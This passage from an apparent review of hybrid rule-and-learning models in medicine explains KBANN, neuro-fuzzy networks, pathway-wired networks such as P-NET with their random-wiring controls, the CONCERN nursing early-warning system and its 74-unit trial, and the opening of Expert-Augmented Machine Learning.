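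Serpen, Tekkedil and Orra (2008), in *A knowledge-based artificial neural network classifier for pulmonary embolism diagnosis*, built the PIOPED criteria into a neural network. This puts the rules inside the model (REML), the arrangement Ng recommends for small datasets. The diabetes tree with two built-in rules was a weak test of that advice. A neural network has more to gain from built-in rules than a tree does, because it normally starts from random weights and must learn everything from patient data. Serpen and colleagues used the knowledge-based artificial neural network (KBANN) design, which Towell and Shavlik (1994) set out in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*.

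### Turning a rule into weights

KBANN gives every condition and every conclusion its own unit, and connects each condition to the conclusions that depend on it. A conclusion unit multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds the products, subtracts a threshold and converts the result into a number between 0 and 1 with the logistic function. The settings depend on the type of rule:

- In an "and" rule with P conditions, each condition has weight w and the threshold is (P − ½)w.
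- In an "or" rule, each condition has weight w and the threshold is w/2.
- A condition that must be absent has weight −w and does not count towards P.

Towell and Shavlik found by experiment that w = 4 works well. A much simplified rule for the lung scan is to suspect a clot if an area receives no blood (b = 1) but does receive air (a = 1). With two conditions, the threshold is 1.5 × 4 = 6. The heart attack unit described earlier had the same settings, so the output is again 0.88 when both conditions hold and 0.12 when only one does. Adding the exception "unless the X-ray shows pneumonia there" gives pneumonia a weight of −4 and leaves the threshold at 6. A patient with both signs and pneumonia then scores 8 − 4 − 6 = −2, which lowers the output to 0.12.

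When several rules lead to the same conclusion, KBANN gives each rule its own unit and joins these units with an "or" unit. Suppose one rule requires conditions 1, 2 and 3, and another requires 4, 5, 6 and 7. If all seven conditions fed a single unit, a threshold low enough for the first rule to activate it would also let a mixture such as 1, 3, 4 and 7 activate it, even though that mixture satisfies neither rule.

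The translation is only approximate, and the error grows when rules build on other rules. An "and" rule whose two conditions are themselves conclusions receives two inputs of 0.88 instead of 1, so its output is 0.74. One level further up, the output is 0.48, and the network no longer reaches the conclusion that the rules imply. A weight of 6 would keep the third-level output at 0.88, but larger weights also push the units' initial outputs closer to 0 or 1, which slows learning.

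Before training, the developer adds inputs that experts consider relevant but the rules omit, such as the patient's age. The program also adds connections with weights near zero between neighbouring levels, so the network can learn relationships missing from the rules. Training then adjusts all the weights by backpropagation, the standard method of tracing an error back through the network.

A network that starts from rules can be confidently wrong. With the squared-error loss common at the time, the correction to an output p is proportional to p(1 − p) as well as to the error. For a healthy patient with an output of 0.88, the correction is only 0.09. Towell and Shavlik chose the cross-entropy loss instead, which was also used in the diabetes network. This loss drops the p(1 − p) factor and makes the correction nearly ten times as large. In their experience, the change shortened training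 and improved accuracy on new cases.

### How many examples the rules replace

Researchers had already trained networks on PIOPED patients without building in the criteria. According to *Acute pulmonary embolism*, one network trained on the scan findings of 1,064 patients, 383 of whom had a clot, outperformed the study's physicians. *Artificial neural network for diagnosis of acute pulmonary embolism* (1995) reports that, on difficult cases, the network outperformed physicians when they used the PIOPED criteria to sort patients into categories, but only matched two experienced physicians when they gave their own probabilities. The categories may therefore have caused part of the physicians' disadvantage, since they carry less information than a percentage.

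A network trained on about a thousand patients can do well without the rules, so any reduction in the data needed has to be measured with smaller training sets. Towell and Shavlik did this on two DNA problems, using ordinary networks for comparison.

The first problem was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that precede genes. The dataset had 53 promoters and 53 other sequences. The rules came from the biological literature and were so strict that they recognised none of the promoters. Even so, KBANN, which started from these rules, needed only about 15 training examples to come within five percentage points of its error rate with 80. The ordinary network needed more than 50 to approach its own best level. KBANN's error rate was about 20 points lower than the ordinary network's on small training sets and about four points lower on the largest.

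The second problem was finding splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts out surplus material during protein production. KBANN again needed only about a third as many examples to approach its best level. But with the largest training set, the ordinary network was two points more accurate. Towell and Shavlik suggest that the rules were too sparse to help much, or that they kept the network from finding a better solution once it had enough data. If the second explanation is right, developers should weaken the rules as records accumulate.

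These curves are the best direct evidence here for Ng's claim about small datasets, though DNA sequences are much tidier than patient records. Each DNA position holds one of four letters, while a scan finding may be missing or two radiologists may read it differently.

Towell and Shavlik also tested which part of the translation helps. When they copied the promoter network's wiring but replaced its weights with small random numbers, the copy was less accurate than KBANN and no better than an ordinary network. They then connected ordinary networks only to the inputs that the rules mention. These networks did worse than fully connected ones. Adding a few of the missing connections improved them, but they never reached KBANN's accuracy. The benefit thus seems to require both the wiring and the starting weights.

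### Neuro-fuzzy networks and the explosion of rules

The systems that Ng lists under REML mostly use fuzzy logic, often an adaptive neuro-fuzzy inference system (ANFIS). In an ANFIS, a heart rate can be partly "normal" and partly "high", so each rule applies to a degree. The standard ANFIS has five layers. The following hypothetical example estimates the risk of a clot from heart rate and D-dimer, a substance whose level in the blood rises when clots break down.

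1. **Membership.** The first layer converts each measurement into degrees between 0 and 1. A heart rate of 105 might be "normal" to degree 0.4 and "high" to degree 0.8, and the patient's D-dimer "normal" to 0.1 and "high" to 0.9. Each category has a bell-shaped curve with an adjustable centre, width and steepness.
2. **Rule strength.** The second layer has one unit for every combination of categories and multiplies the degrees. "Heart rate high and D-dimer high" has strength 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The other three combinations have strengths of 0.36, 0.08 and 0.04.
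3. **Normalisation.** The third layer divides each strength by their total, 1.20, which gives shares of 0.60, 0.30, 0.07 and 0.03.
4. **Rule outputs.** Each rule has its own formula, a constant plus a weighted sum of the measurements. Suppose the four formulas give this patient risks of 0.70, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.05. The fourth layer multiplies each risk by the rule's share.
5. **Sum.** The last layer adds the four products and returns a risk of 0.56.

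Experts can write the initial categories and rules, and training then adjusts the curves and formulas. If there are two measurements with two categories each, a doctor can read all four rules in a minute. But the number of rules grows quickly as the developer adds measurements, because the second layer needs a unit for every combination of categories. With three categories for each of n measurements, there are 3ⁿ rules, each with n + 1 numbers in its formula.

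| Inputs | Rules | Numbers to fit in the formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 27 |
| 5 | 243 | 1,458 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 649,539 |
| 20 | about 3.5 billion | about 73 billion |

Ten inputs are few for a hospital record, but having a rule for every combination of their categories would require estimating about 610 numbers for each of the 1,064 PIOPED patients. Even if no two patients had the same combination, more than 98% of the combinations would not occur in the data. An expert writing one rule a minute would need 123 eight-hour days to fill the gaps.

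ANFIS can therefore suit small datasets only if the developer also keeps the number of inputs small. Some developers do this by compressing the inputs first. Ng describes a system for stroke patients that combines ANFIS with principal component analysis, which replaces many measurements with a few weighted mixtures of them. This limits the number of rules but makes them much harder to read, because a condition such as "if component 2 is high" means little to a doctor when component 2 blends blood pressure, age and glucose.

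Another remedy uses knowledge about which measurements belong together. If the ten inputs acted in five pairs, a developer could build five small systems with nine rules each, then combine their five outputs with 3⁵ = 243 further rules. The total would be 288 rules instead of 59,049.

### Why known structure saves data

Samadi, Kiefer and colleagues (2022) worked out this idea for yes-or-no data in *A training strategy for hybrid models to break the curse of dimensionality*. Their structured hybrid model consists of modules that each receive only some of the inputs. Experts choose each module's inputs, and the module learns from the data what to do with them.

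Nine yes-or-no inputs have 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations, and a learner without information about their structure may need the outcome for each. If the inputs are split into three modules of three, each module has 2³ = 8 possible combinations, and a final module combines their three yes-or-no answers in another 8. The learner then has to determine 4 × 8 = 32 entries instead of up to 512.

The structure also makes it possible to deduce outcomes for patients unlike any in the records. Suppose one patient died and another survived, and they differ only in their inputs to the first module, with pattern X for one and Y for the other. The module must output different values for X and Y, because the patients' other inputs are the same. If another such pair shows that the outputs for Y and Z also differ, then X and Z must produce the same output, since the module can only output 0 or 1. A known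 outcome for a patient with pattern X therefore also applies to any patient with pattern Z and the same remaining inputs. The algorithm repeats such steps until it has filled in every combination of inputs or can deduce no more.

Samadi and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 8 to 12 inputs. When the training data covered 20% of all combinations, the hybrid's mean accuracy was 0.93, compared with 0.86 for a deep neural network and 0.72 for logistic regression. At 40%, the figures were 0.99, 0.91 and 0.72. The published comparison labels all these figures as medians, but the hybrid's figures match its means. Its median at 20% was 0.98, so the comparison probably understates its lead. With 200 training cases, the hybrid's accuracy also held up as the number of inputs rose, while the other models' accuracy fell.

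However, the hybrid had a large advantage because the researchers had generated the data from the same structure they gave it. The experiment shows how much a correct structure can help, but in medicine, a structure is rarely certain to be correct.

An application to 63 COVID-19 patients in intensive care, 27 of whom died, shows the difficulty. The model assigned age and two body mass index (BMI) features to one module and oxygenation and urine output to another. A decision tree had chosen the features and cut-offs using the same patients' outcomes, so later tests on those patients were not independent. One of the BMI features grouped a BMI of 25 with 33 but put 28 in the opposite category. That grouping has no obvious medical reason, and with only 63 patients it may well be due to chance.

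### Networks wired by biological pathways

Genetic datasets often have far more variables than patients, so developers are strongly tempted to borrow structure from existing knowledge. Biologists have catalogued pathways, which are groups of genes and proteins that act together in a process such as DNA repair, and developers can use these catalogues to decide which units in a neural network to connect.

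The best-known example is P-NET, which Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues (2021) presented in *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery*. It predicts whether a patient's prostate cancer has spread to other parts of the body. *A systematic review of biologically-informed deep learning models for cancer* explains that each gene has three inputs, which record mutations, extra copies and lost copies. These inputs feed one unit for the gene, which connects only to pathways that contain that gene, and small pathways feed the larger ones they belong to.

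P-NET has about 71,000 weights, while a fully connected network with the same units would have more than 270 million. For the 1,013 patients in the data, that is about 70 weights per patient instead of more than 266,000. Any scheme that removed 99.97% of the connections would cut the weights by the same amount, so this comparison doesn't show that the biology itself helps. To test that, researchers have to remove the biology while leaving out the same share of connections.

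In *Sparsity is All You Need*, Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025) took 15 published pathway-based models and built a second version of each, with random associations in place of the biological ones. When they randomised networks with pathway wiring, they kept the number of connections to each unit the same. They ran each version 20 times. The table shows the models they scored by AUROC, with a range for P-NET because they randomised it in more than one way.

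| Model | Prediction | Pathway information | Random information |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-NET | Prostate cancer state | 0.899 | 0.887–0.896 |
| PINNet | Alzheimer's disease | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| DeepKEGG | Cancer recurrence | 0.892 | 0.897 |
| PathCNN | Long or short survival | 0.745 | 0.746 |
| PathGNN | Long or short survival | 0.693 | 0.687 |
| PASNet | Long or short survival | 0.600 | 0.608 |

None of the 15 models did significantly better with real pathways than with random ones, and three did significantly worse. A few of the ties tell us little, because PASNet barely beats guessing with either wiring and PINNet has almost no room to improve. But the overall result is hard to explain away, especially since the researchers trained the random versions with settings chosen for the pathway models, which if anything favoured the real pathways.

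The level of sparsity in biological pathways gave no particular advantage either. Caranzano and colleagues varied the share of missing connections from 60% to 99% in five models. The share set by the pathways never performed significantly better than the best alternative, and in two models it performed significantly worse. Developers can therefore choose the level of sparsity by validation, as they would any other setting.

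A later study from P-NET's research group supports the same conclusion about accuracy. In *Expanding P-NET, a multi-purpose biologically informed deep learning framework*, Glettig, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared a new version of P-NET with a random network that had the same number of connections. In the text, they call P-NET's performance superior, with a median AUROC of 0.91. In the caption to the comparison, however, they describe the sparse networks, including the random one, as similar to a random forest, a fully connected network and a support vector machine (another standard learned model), so even the benefit of having fewer connections is doubtful on this task.

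Glettig and colleagues make a better case for P-NET's explanations. Across repeated training runs, P-NET gave more consistent importance scores to its pathway units than the random network did. This result would be less impressive if the random network had new connections in every run, because its units would then have different inputs each time and their scores would be expected to vary. For individual genes, the random forest and the support vector machine gave more stable rankings than any of the neural networks.

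Caranzano and colleagues found that real pathways had little advantage over random ones in the choice of genes. Among the 100 most important features in DeepKEGG, 21 had known links to tumours with the real pathways and 20 with random ones. The pathway scores also need checking, since a unit may score highly simply because it has many connections. In *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, researchers retrained P-NET from different starting weights and on artificial control data, then corrected its scores for this bias.

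The design of the random control affects how much a tie can prove. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026), a study of networks modelled on the fly's visual system, warns that matching only the numbers of units and connections is usually insufficient. A stricter control also preserves how many connections each unit has. Suppose a well-studied cancer gene belongs to fifty pathways. A control that assigns it to three random pathways changes both which pathways it belongs to and how many. A control that assigns it to fifty random pathways retains a hint that the gene is important. A tie with this second control shows that the particular pathways add little, but the number of connections may still carry useful knowledge.

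Pathway wiring did not improve accuracy, a result similar to one in Towell and Shavlik's experiment three decades earlier. P-NET takes its connections from biology but learns its weights from the data, much like their promoter network with random starting weights, which did no better than an ordinary network. A pathway catalogue lists which genes belong together but seldom specifies whether a mutation raises or lowers the risk of metastasis, whereas the PIOPED criteria specify which scan findings make a clot more likely. Ng's advice on small datasets is therefore better supported for networks that start from rules about what raises or lowers risk than for networks that take only their connections from prior knowledge.

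### Wrong rules and overwritten rules

To test how much error built-in rules can contain, Towell and Shavlik deliberately damaged the promoter rules. Adding irrelevant conditions did little harm. KBANN still beat an ordinary network with one irrelevant condition added for every two original ones, and also when up to 10% of the rules were deleted. Reversing conditions was far worse, and once 30% of them were reversed, KBANN did worse than a network with no rules. Training can reduce the weight of an irrelevant condition, but it has to move the weight of a reversed one from −4 to about 4, and a small dataset may not contain enough evidence for such a large change.

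Clinical rules also often fail because they use the wrong cut-off. The diabetes rule in the previous section applied what looks like a fasting glucose limit to a two-hour test. A KBANN that received only the answer to "is glucose at least 126?" could learn to give that answer less weight, but it could not move the limit to 140 without the glucose value itself as an additional input. ANFIS can shift the limit because training moves its curves, but its labels can then become misleading. If the centre of "high heart rate" moves to 75 beats a minute, the rule's wording stays the same but no longer means what a doctor would assume.

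KBANN's weights can drift as well. Towell and Shavlik describe a penalty that discourages this by adding the following term to the loss for each weight v with starting value v₀:

λ(v − v₀)² / (1 + (v − v₀)²)

Without λ, the penalty is 0.5 for a change of 1, 0.94 for a change of 4 and 0.99 for a change of 10. Because the penalty levels off below 1, training can change a few weights drastically with little extra penalty, while the penalties for small changes to many weights add up. A doctor could then compare the trained network with the original rules and find only a few differences. Towell and Shavlik did not use the penalty in the experiments above, so their accuracy figures come from networks trained without any penalty for departing from the rules.

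Developers can also freeze selected weights. In the splice-junction network, units that only encoded definitions stayed fixed during training. A network for lung scans could fix the definition of a mismatch and use the data to revise how many mismatches make a clot likely. Towell and Shavlik's *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* describes how to extract readable rules from a trained network, so developers can inspect what changed during training. The extracted rules closely matched the network's accuracy on molecular biology problems.

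These techniques add work whenever medicine changes. Ng lists tuning, optimisation and maintenance among the difficulties of the pulmonary embolism network. With a separate rule engine, a hospital can edit an outdated criterion directly, but with KBANN the developer has to translate the new rule, retrain the network and test it again. More recent systems for pulmonary embolism often keep the clinical rules outside the model. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Integration of ECG and Molecular Biomarkers in Pulmonary Embolism* (2026), a review, describes a neural network that takes clinical probability scores as inputs alongside laboratory results. It also describes a model trained on patients' records over time that outperformed the Wells and revised Geneva scores, particularly in outpatients. Doctors use these two checklists to estimate the chance of a clot.

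## Hospital deterioration: expert-chosen inputs for a learned model

Patients on a hospital ward may have an abnormal pulse, blood pressure or breathing rate for several hours before a cardiac arrest or an emergency transfer to intensive care. Hospitals use early warning scores to catch this decline. Two common scores, the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) and the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), give points for abnormal vital signs, as many emergency triage scores do. Nurses may notice trouble even sooner, from a paler face or slight confusion. They then check the patient more often and write more in the record, but doctors seldom read these entries.

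The CONCERN early warning system (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses) uses these changes in record-keeping to predict deterioration. Clinical experts helped decide which entries to count, and a learned model weighs the counts. CONCERN belongs with the systems that put rules before the model (RBML) because experts select and transform its inputs, although it has no classical rule engine and no if-then statement that concludes a patient is getting worse. Some of the transformations amount to simple rules, such as "if the nurse took this reading at an unusual hour, count it separately". The expert intervals in the diabetes experiment had the same role.

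### What the inputs count

*Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021) describes the second version of the model. Its measurement inputs count only how often nurses entered a reading, so a pulse of 150 counts the same as a pulse of 72.

| Input | Number |
|---|---|
| Readings of pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure, temperature and oxygen saturation | 5 |
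| All five readings taken together, or only one taken | 2 |
| Written comments on each of the five | 5 |
| As-needed drug given, scheduled drug withheld | 2 |
| Nursing note written | 1 |
| Topics in nursing notes, such as chest pain, infection or abnormal mental state | 21 |
| Time, such as the month and the hour of the day | 4 |

The model counts each of the first 15 inputs separately for common and uncommon times of day, which brings the total to 55. It also uses background information, such as the patient's demographics and location in the hospital.

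Someone who knew only the database would probably have missed several of these. Breathing rate, for example, is the one vital sign that nurses measure by hand in patients who are not on a ventilator, so an extra entry means that a nurse chose to count it again. A comment on oxygen saturation may be a nurse's warning to the doctor that a patient is getting worse, even though the reading is normal, because the nurse has to keep increasing the oxygen supply to hold it there.

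Withheld drugs are also easy to overlook. The record of drugs given differs from the doctors' orders when a nurse decides against giving a drug, such as a blood pressure tablet to a patient whose pressure is already low. An analyst might assume that the record just repeats the orders and discard it.

All this assumes that nurses who record more than the hospital requires are worried about the patient. Rossetti and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot always tell an expert's actions from an inexperienced nurse's in the data. A new nurse who checks everyone twice could produce the same counts as an experienced one who has noticed something wrong.

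### From counts to a coloured circle

The program calculates the score every hour by adding up the entries from the past 12 hours and feeding the totals to a logistic regression, according to the protocol for the system's trial, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021). The developers trained the model to predict death, cardiac arrest, sepsis, an unplanned transfer to intensive care or a call to the rapid response team, which treats ward patients in sudden decline. They chose logistic regression because clinicians wanted a model they could understand, and because it was the easiest kind to run on one health system's computers.

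With hypothetical weights for three of the inputs, the calculation looks like this:

score = −4.5 + 0.3 × (breathing-rate readings at uncommon times) + 0.6 × (comments on oxygen) + 0.8 × (scheduled drugs withheld)

risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−score))

A patient with none of these entries has a risk of 1.1%. If a nurse took four extra breathing-rate readings, wrote two comments on oxygen and withheld one drug, the score is −1.3 and the risk is 21%.

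Nurses and doctors see a coloured circle next to the patient's name in their usual patient list instead of this number. Green means low risk, yellow means increased risk and red means the patient already shows signs of deterioration. The circle stays grey until the patient has 12 hours of records, and an asterisk marks a colour that changed within the past hour. A double click opens a page that shows the factors behind the colour and how it changed over 72 hours. The system sounds no alarm because clinicians told the developers they did not want more interruptions.

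The developers set the cut-offs so that 2–3% of patients would be red. For yellow, the protocol gives a target of 20–25% in one place and 10% in another. Rossetti and colleagues expect yellow to be the most useful colour, since staff usually already know that a red patient is deteriorating. The nurse who made the entries may well know about a yellow patient too. The coloured circle mainly helps the rest of the team, especially doctors who cover several units and have little time to read nursing notes.

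### The 42-hour lead

In the developers' own data, the colours separated patients well by risk. Rossetti and colleagues measured the hazard, the rate at which patients who have had no event so far have their first one. The events were death, cardiac arrest, sepsis, an unplanned transfer to intensive care and a rapid response. The hazard was 3.4 times as high for yellow patients as for green ones, and 13.3 times as high for red ones as for green. When the researchers put CONCERN, MEWS and NEWS into one model, a red circle multiplied the hazard by 6.69, a high MEWS by 1.74 and a high NEWS by 1.59.

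This comparison makes CONCERN look somewhat better than it is. MEWS and NEWS use much the same vital signs, so each score's hazard ratio reflects only part of their shared effect. A patient with high scores on both has 1.74 × 1.59 = 2.8 times the hazard of a patient with the same CONCERN colour and two low scores, so the values that CONCERN ignores still help predict the outcome. Two of the five events, transfers and rapid responses, are also decisions by staff. A worried nurse records more and is more likely to call for help, so CONCERN partly predicts what the nurse will do next.

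The best-known claim about CONCERN is that it detects deterioration 42 hours earlier than other scores. The figure comes from a likelihood ratio:

L = share with this score among patients who have an event h hours later / share with this score among patients who do not

The ratio for a red CONCERN circle 48 hours before an event was about the same as the ratio for a high MEWS or NEWS 6 hours before one. This does not mean that CONCERN flags the same patients 42 hours sooner, because two scores with equal ratios can flag very different shares of the patients who will deteriorate. Suppose that 10% of these patients have a red circle 48 hours before an event, compared with 2% of other patients, and that 30% have a high NEWS 6 hours before an event, compared with 6% of others. Both ratios are 5, but NEWS flags three times as many of the patients who will deteriorate, and the red circle misses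 90% of them at 48 hours.

### A trial in 74 hospital units

Good predictions help patients only if staff act on them, so Rossetti and colleagues tested CONCERN in a year-long trial in two US health systems, published in April 2025. They randomised whole hospital units because clinicians move around and would otherwise have mixed the two groups. The protocol planned for 86 units, but the trial included 74. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%* reports that 28 acute care units and 9 intensive care units used CONCERN, while 25 acute care units and 12 intensive care units gave usual care. The units admitted about 60,000 patients. Columbia University's project page, *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)*, gives the main results.

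| Outcome | With CONCERN, compared with usual care |
|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 35.6% lower risk |
| Length of stay | 11.2% shorter, later corrected to about 4% |
| Sepsis | 7.5% lower risk |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 24.9% higher risk |

*Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 28 randomised trials, cites a 2026 notice from the trial's researchers that corrects the ratio of lengths of stay to 0.96 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 0.99). For the average stay of about six days projected in the protocol, a 4% reduction would be about six hours. In 2025, Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* had announced a reduction of more than half a day.

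The fall in deaths is the most important result. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 0.55% of patients died in units with CONCERN and 0.95% in units with usual care, or one fewer death per 250 patients. If the two groups were about the same size, roughly 165 patients died in the CONCERN group and 285 in the usual-care group. The unadjusted fall is 42%, larger than the published 35.6%. The usual-care group had more intensive care units, where patients are more likely to die, and this may explain some of the difference.

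This is a remarkably large effect for a coloured circle that staff can ignore. The researchers had planned a trial big enough to detect a 24% fall. The protocol also assumed 37.5 deaths per 10,000 patient days, or about 2.2% of patients over a six-day stay, which is more than twice the rate under usual care. One possible reason deaths were rarer is that the protocol excluded patients in hospice or palliative care. If the researchers also excluded patients who entered palliative care during their stay, CONCERN could have lowered the death count partly by prompting staff to move patients to palliative care earlier.

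Other trials of predictive alerts give little reason to expect such a benefit. Yin and colleagues estimate an odds ratio for death of 1.22 for these alerts, where values above 1 mean more deaths than under usual care. The 95% interval runs from 0.61 to 2.31, so the alerts could have either prevented deaths or caused them. The estimate excludes CONCERN because that trial mixed intensive care with other units. Yin and colleagues found no randomised trial that directly compared rule-based with predictive alerts.

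The trial also cannot show that expert-chosen inputs saved lives, because it compared usual care with a package that included the model, the display, staff training and a local "champion" who promoted the system on each unit. A circle driven by NEWS or by a model with other inputs might have worked just as well with the same training and support.

### More patients in intensive care

CONCERN may have prevented deaths through the increase in unplanned transfers to intensive care. If doctors learn sooner that a patient is deteriorating, they can move the patient before a cardiac arrest. Yin and colleagues note that the trial had more transfers and a lower risk of death, and warn against treating every transfer as a bad outcome.

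Some of the additional transfers may instead have been unnecessary. A doctor who saw a yellow circle could move a patient who would have recovered on the ward, taking up a scarce bed and exposing the patient to the risks of intensive care. If 4% of patients under usual care had an unplanned transfer, a 25% rise would make that 5%, or 2.5 more transfers for each death avoided. Most hospitals would accept that ratio, but it would double to 5 if the starting rate were 8%.

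The mix of units also affects the number of transfers, because patients already in intensive care cannot transfer to it from a ward. The CONCERN group had more acute care units, so it would have shown more transfers even without the system, unless the analysis fully adjusted for the difference. The protocol did include a plan to allow for different baselines in the two kinds of unit.

Units in both groups were in the same hospitals and may have competed for intensive care beds. If CONCERN units filled those beds earlier, some patients in the other units may have waited longer and done worse. Part of the measured benefit would then reflect worse outcomes in the other units, and the benefit would shrink once every unit had the system. Liu, who summarised the trial for JournalFeed, advises hospitals to increase their intensive care capacity before adopting CONCERN.

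Data on what happened after the transfers would help decide between these explanations. If most of the additional patients needed a ventilator or drugs to support their blood pressure, the transfers were probably justified. If most returned to the ward within a day without such treatment, many were probably unnecessary.

### Fewer inputs or the whole record

Experts greatly reduce the data a model uses by choosing its inputs. At one of CONCERN's two development sites, the database held about 5,600 data points per patient, while the model has 55 inputs. The alternative is to give a model every measurement, code and note in the record and have it learn the useful patterns during training.

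Estimating a weight for each input is difficult with few patients. Suppose a hospital has records of 2,000 patients, 60 of whom deteriorated. A regression with 5,000 inputs would have about 83 weights per deteriorating patient and could easily fit coincidences instead of real patterns. Even with 55 inputs, there would be only about one deteriorating patient per weight, which is too few for reliable estimates. A small hospital would need a much shorter list than CONCERN's, or weights estimated at a larger hospital. CONCERN does not show that expert-chosen inputs reduce the need for data, because its databases covered more than 312,000 patients.

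Roe, Jawa and colleagues tested expert selection more directly, with four kinds of model that predicted death in patients with severe asthma. When clinicians helped to filter the laboratory inputs, the models became simpler and their performance changed little. When the researchers used a statistical score alone to choose inputs, it found clinically meaningful combinations with only low to moderate precision, so they concluded that it could not replace the clinicians.

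Two results from 2026, described earlier, suggest that expert knowledge helps less as training data grows. The gain was modest in the healthcare benchmark, which had a few thousand training cases, and almost zero in the much larger Spanish sepsis study. These studies differ in disease, model and form of knowledge, so they do not show how much data a whole-record model would need to outperform one with expert inputs. To find out, researchers would have to train both kinds of model on the same, increasingly large samples of patients.

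Expert-chosen inputs suit rare diseases, and developers in that field have favoured them. Eight of the 13 hybrids in *Diagnosis support systems for rare diseases* used expert-selected inputs, and all eight targeted a single disease, such as thalassaemia or Marfan syndrome. Datasets for single diseases had a median of only 50 patients, far too few for a model with thousands of inputs. But the evidence that these systems work is thin. None of the eight was tested beyond its original data, and only two of the other five were. An expert's list of inputs can suit one clinic's patients by chance, particularly if the expert has already seen their records.

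A model also cannot learn from inputs that experts leave out. CONCERN cannot learn that a pulse of 150 is dangerous, because it never receives the pulse. It cannot detect a worsening laboratory result that nobody comments on. The hazard figures for MEWS and NEWS suggest that these omissions weaken the model. The obvious remedy is to add the vital signs as inputs, which would make the model only slightly harder to explain.

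CONCERN's explanations are limited too, because they do not identify the patient's illness. A doctor who opens the page behind a yellow circle might learn that the nurse took extra breathing-rate readings and withheld a drug, which tells the doctor whom to ask. Rossetti and colleagues showed prototypes to 17 nurses and 6 physicians. Some said the patterns matched their own practice, but the testers also saw the absence of clinical values as a weakness of the model.

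### When recording habits change

CONCERN measures staff behaviour, which can change even when the patient's condition does not. In the hypothetical case with a 21% risk, a nurse with twice the usual number of patients that night may not have time for the four extra readings or the two comments. With only the withheld drug on record, the estimated risk falls to 2.4%. Understaffing would then remove the warning when it is most needed, even though the patient is just as ill.

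Late entries have a milder effect. Clinicians in the prototype tests raised the problem that nurses sometimes complete their records in a batch. With its 12-hour window, the program eventually counts most delayed entries, but a comment written six hours late raises the score six hours late.

A new policy can push the score the other way. Suppose a hospital requires three more breathing-rate readings every 12 hours, at times the model treats as uncommon. With the weights above, this would multiply every patient's predicted odds of deterioration by about 2.5, although nobody has become sicker. If the cut-offs always mark the same share of patients, a change that affects everyone equally would not alter who is marked. But if only one ward adopted the policy, its patients would get coloured circles that would otherwise go to sicker patients elsewhere.

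The meaning of CONCERN's inputs depends as much on a hospital's software as on its policy. The two development sites used different record systems, and one database held about 5,600 data points per patient while the other held about 1,000. Three comments may therefore not mean the same thing at a third hospital as in New York or Boston. Monitors that send readings straight to the record would also make the counts much less informative, since they take readings whether or not anyone is worried. Rossetti and colleagues expect nurses to write more comments in that case, and they plan to adapt the model. The trial did not test how well CONCERN works in new health systems, because both participating systems had also supplied development data. Columbia now offers a toolkit to other hospitals.

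The circle can also change what nurses record. A nurse who sees yellow may check the patient more often, and the extra readings raise the next score. A green circle may lead to fewer checks and so fewer chances for the score to rise. The protocol acknowledges that clinicians might overlook patients with a green circle, and clinicians were told in training to treat the colour as one source of information among several.

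Staff have reacted to other alerts in similar ways. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a scoping review, describes a Canadian study of CHARTwatch, another deterioration alert. Nurses used its risk information to guide monitoring and to assign patients to nurses. Yin and colleagues report that in a trial of another system, CoMET, clinicians tended to move sicker patients to the beds where the display was on. If CONCERN prompted a charge nurse to assign fewer other patients to a yellow patient's nurse, that nurse would have more time to write, and the score would probably rise again.

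These reactions make retraining risky. When extra attention prevents a cardiac arrest, the record shows many entries followed by a good outcome, and a model trained on such records would learn that frequent checks signal safety. Transfers distort the data in the other direction, because the model also predicts transfers. If a red circle leads a doctor to move a patient to intensive care, the prediction counts as correct whether or not the patient needed to go.

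A whole-record model has much the same weakness, since the timing of tests and notes also reflects what staff do. But a hospital using CONCERN knows which habits the model depends on, so it can track the number of readings and comments per patient on each ward and investigate when that number changes but the rate of deaths and cardiac arrests does not. In the trial's "silent mode", the program calculated scores without showing them. A hospital could keep a few wards in this mode and compare their records with those of other wards to measure how much the circles change what nurses write.

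## Intensive care: clinicians correct the rules a model has learned

CONCERN's experts chose the model's inputs before training. Experts can also weaken or remove patterns that make no medical sense after a model has learned them. Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019) developed a method for this in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* and tested it on predicting deaths in intensive care. The method is a form of rules in training (RMLT), because the program uses the clinicians' judgements to fit the final model but not to assess patients. Unlike the weighted loss in the diabetes experiment, which gave some patients more influence on training, this method gives some rules less influence.

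### From trees to a questionnaire

The method has five steps:

1. A program trains a boosted-tree model, a series of small decision trees in which each tree reduces the errors of the ones before it.
2. It cuts the trees into rules. Each path through a tree becomes an if-then statement with conditions such as "age over 75, systolic blood pressure under 80 and coma score under 10". A patient who meets all the conditions gets a 1 for that rule, and everyone else gets a 0.
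3. A sparse regression gives each rule a weight. A penalty on the size of the weights pushes most of them to exactly zero, and those rules drop out.
4. Clinicians compare the patients who fit each remaining rule with the whole sample. They judge on a five-point scale whether the group's risk is lower or higher. They see the group's typical values and ranges, but not how many of its members died.
5. The program ranks the rules by the actual death rate and again by the clinicians' average answer. It then refits the weights and penalises rules whose two ranks differ, or drops the worst of them.

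The first three steps are an older algorithm called RuleFit. In the original experiment, the trees produced about 2,000 rules and the sparse regression kept 126.

### The disagreement score

The penalty for a rule depends on how far apart its two ranks are and on how well the clinicians agree with each other:

disagreement = |rank in the records − rank by clinicians| / standard deviation of the clinicians' answers

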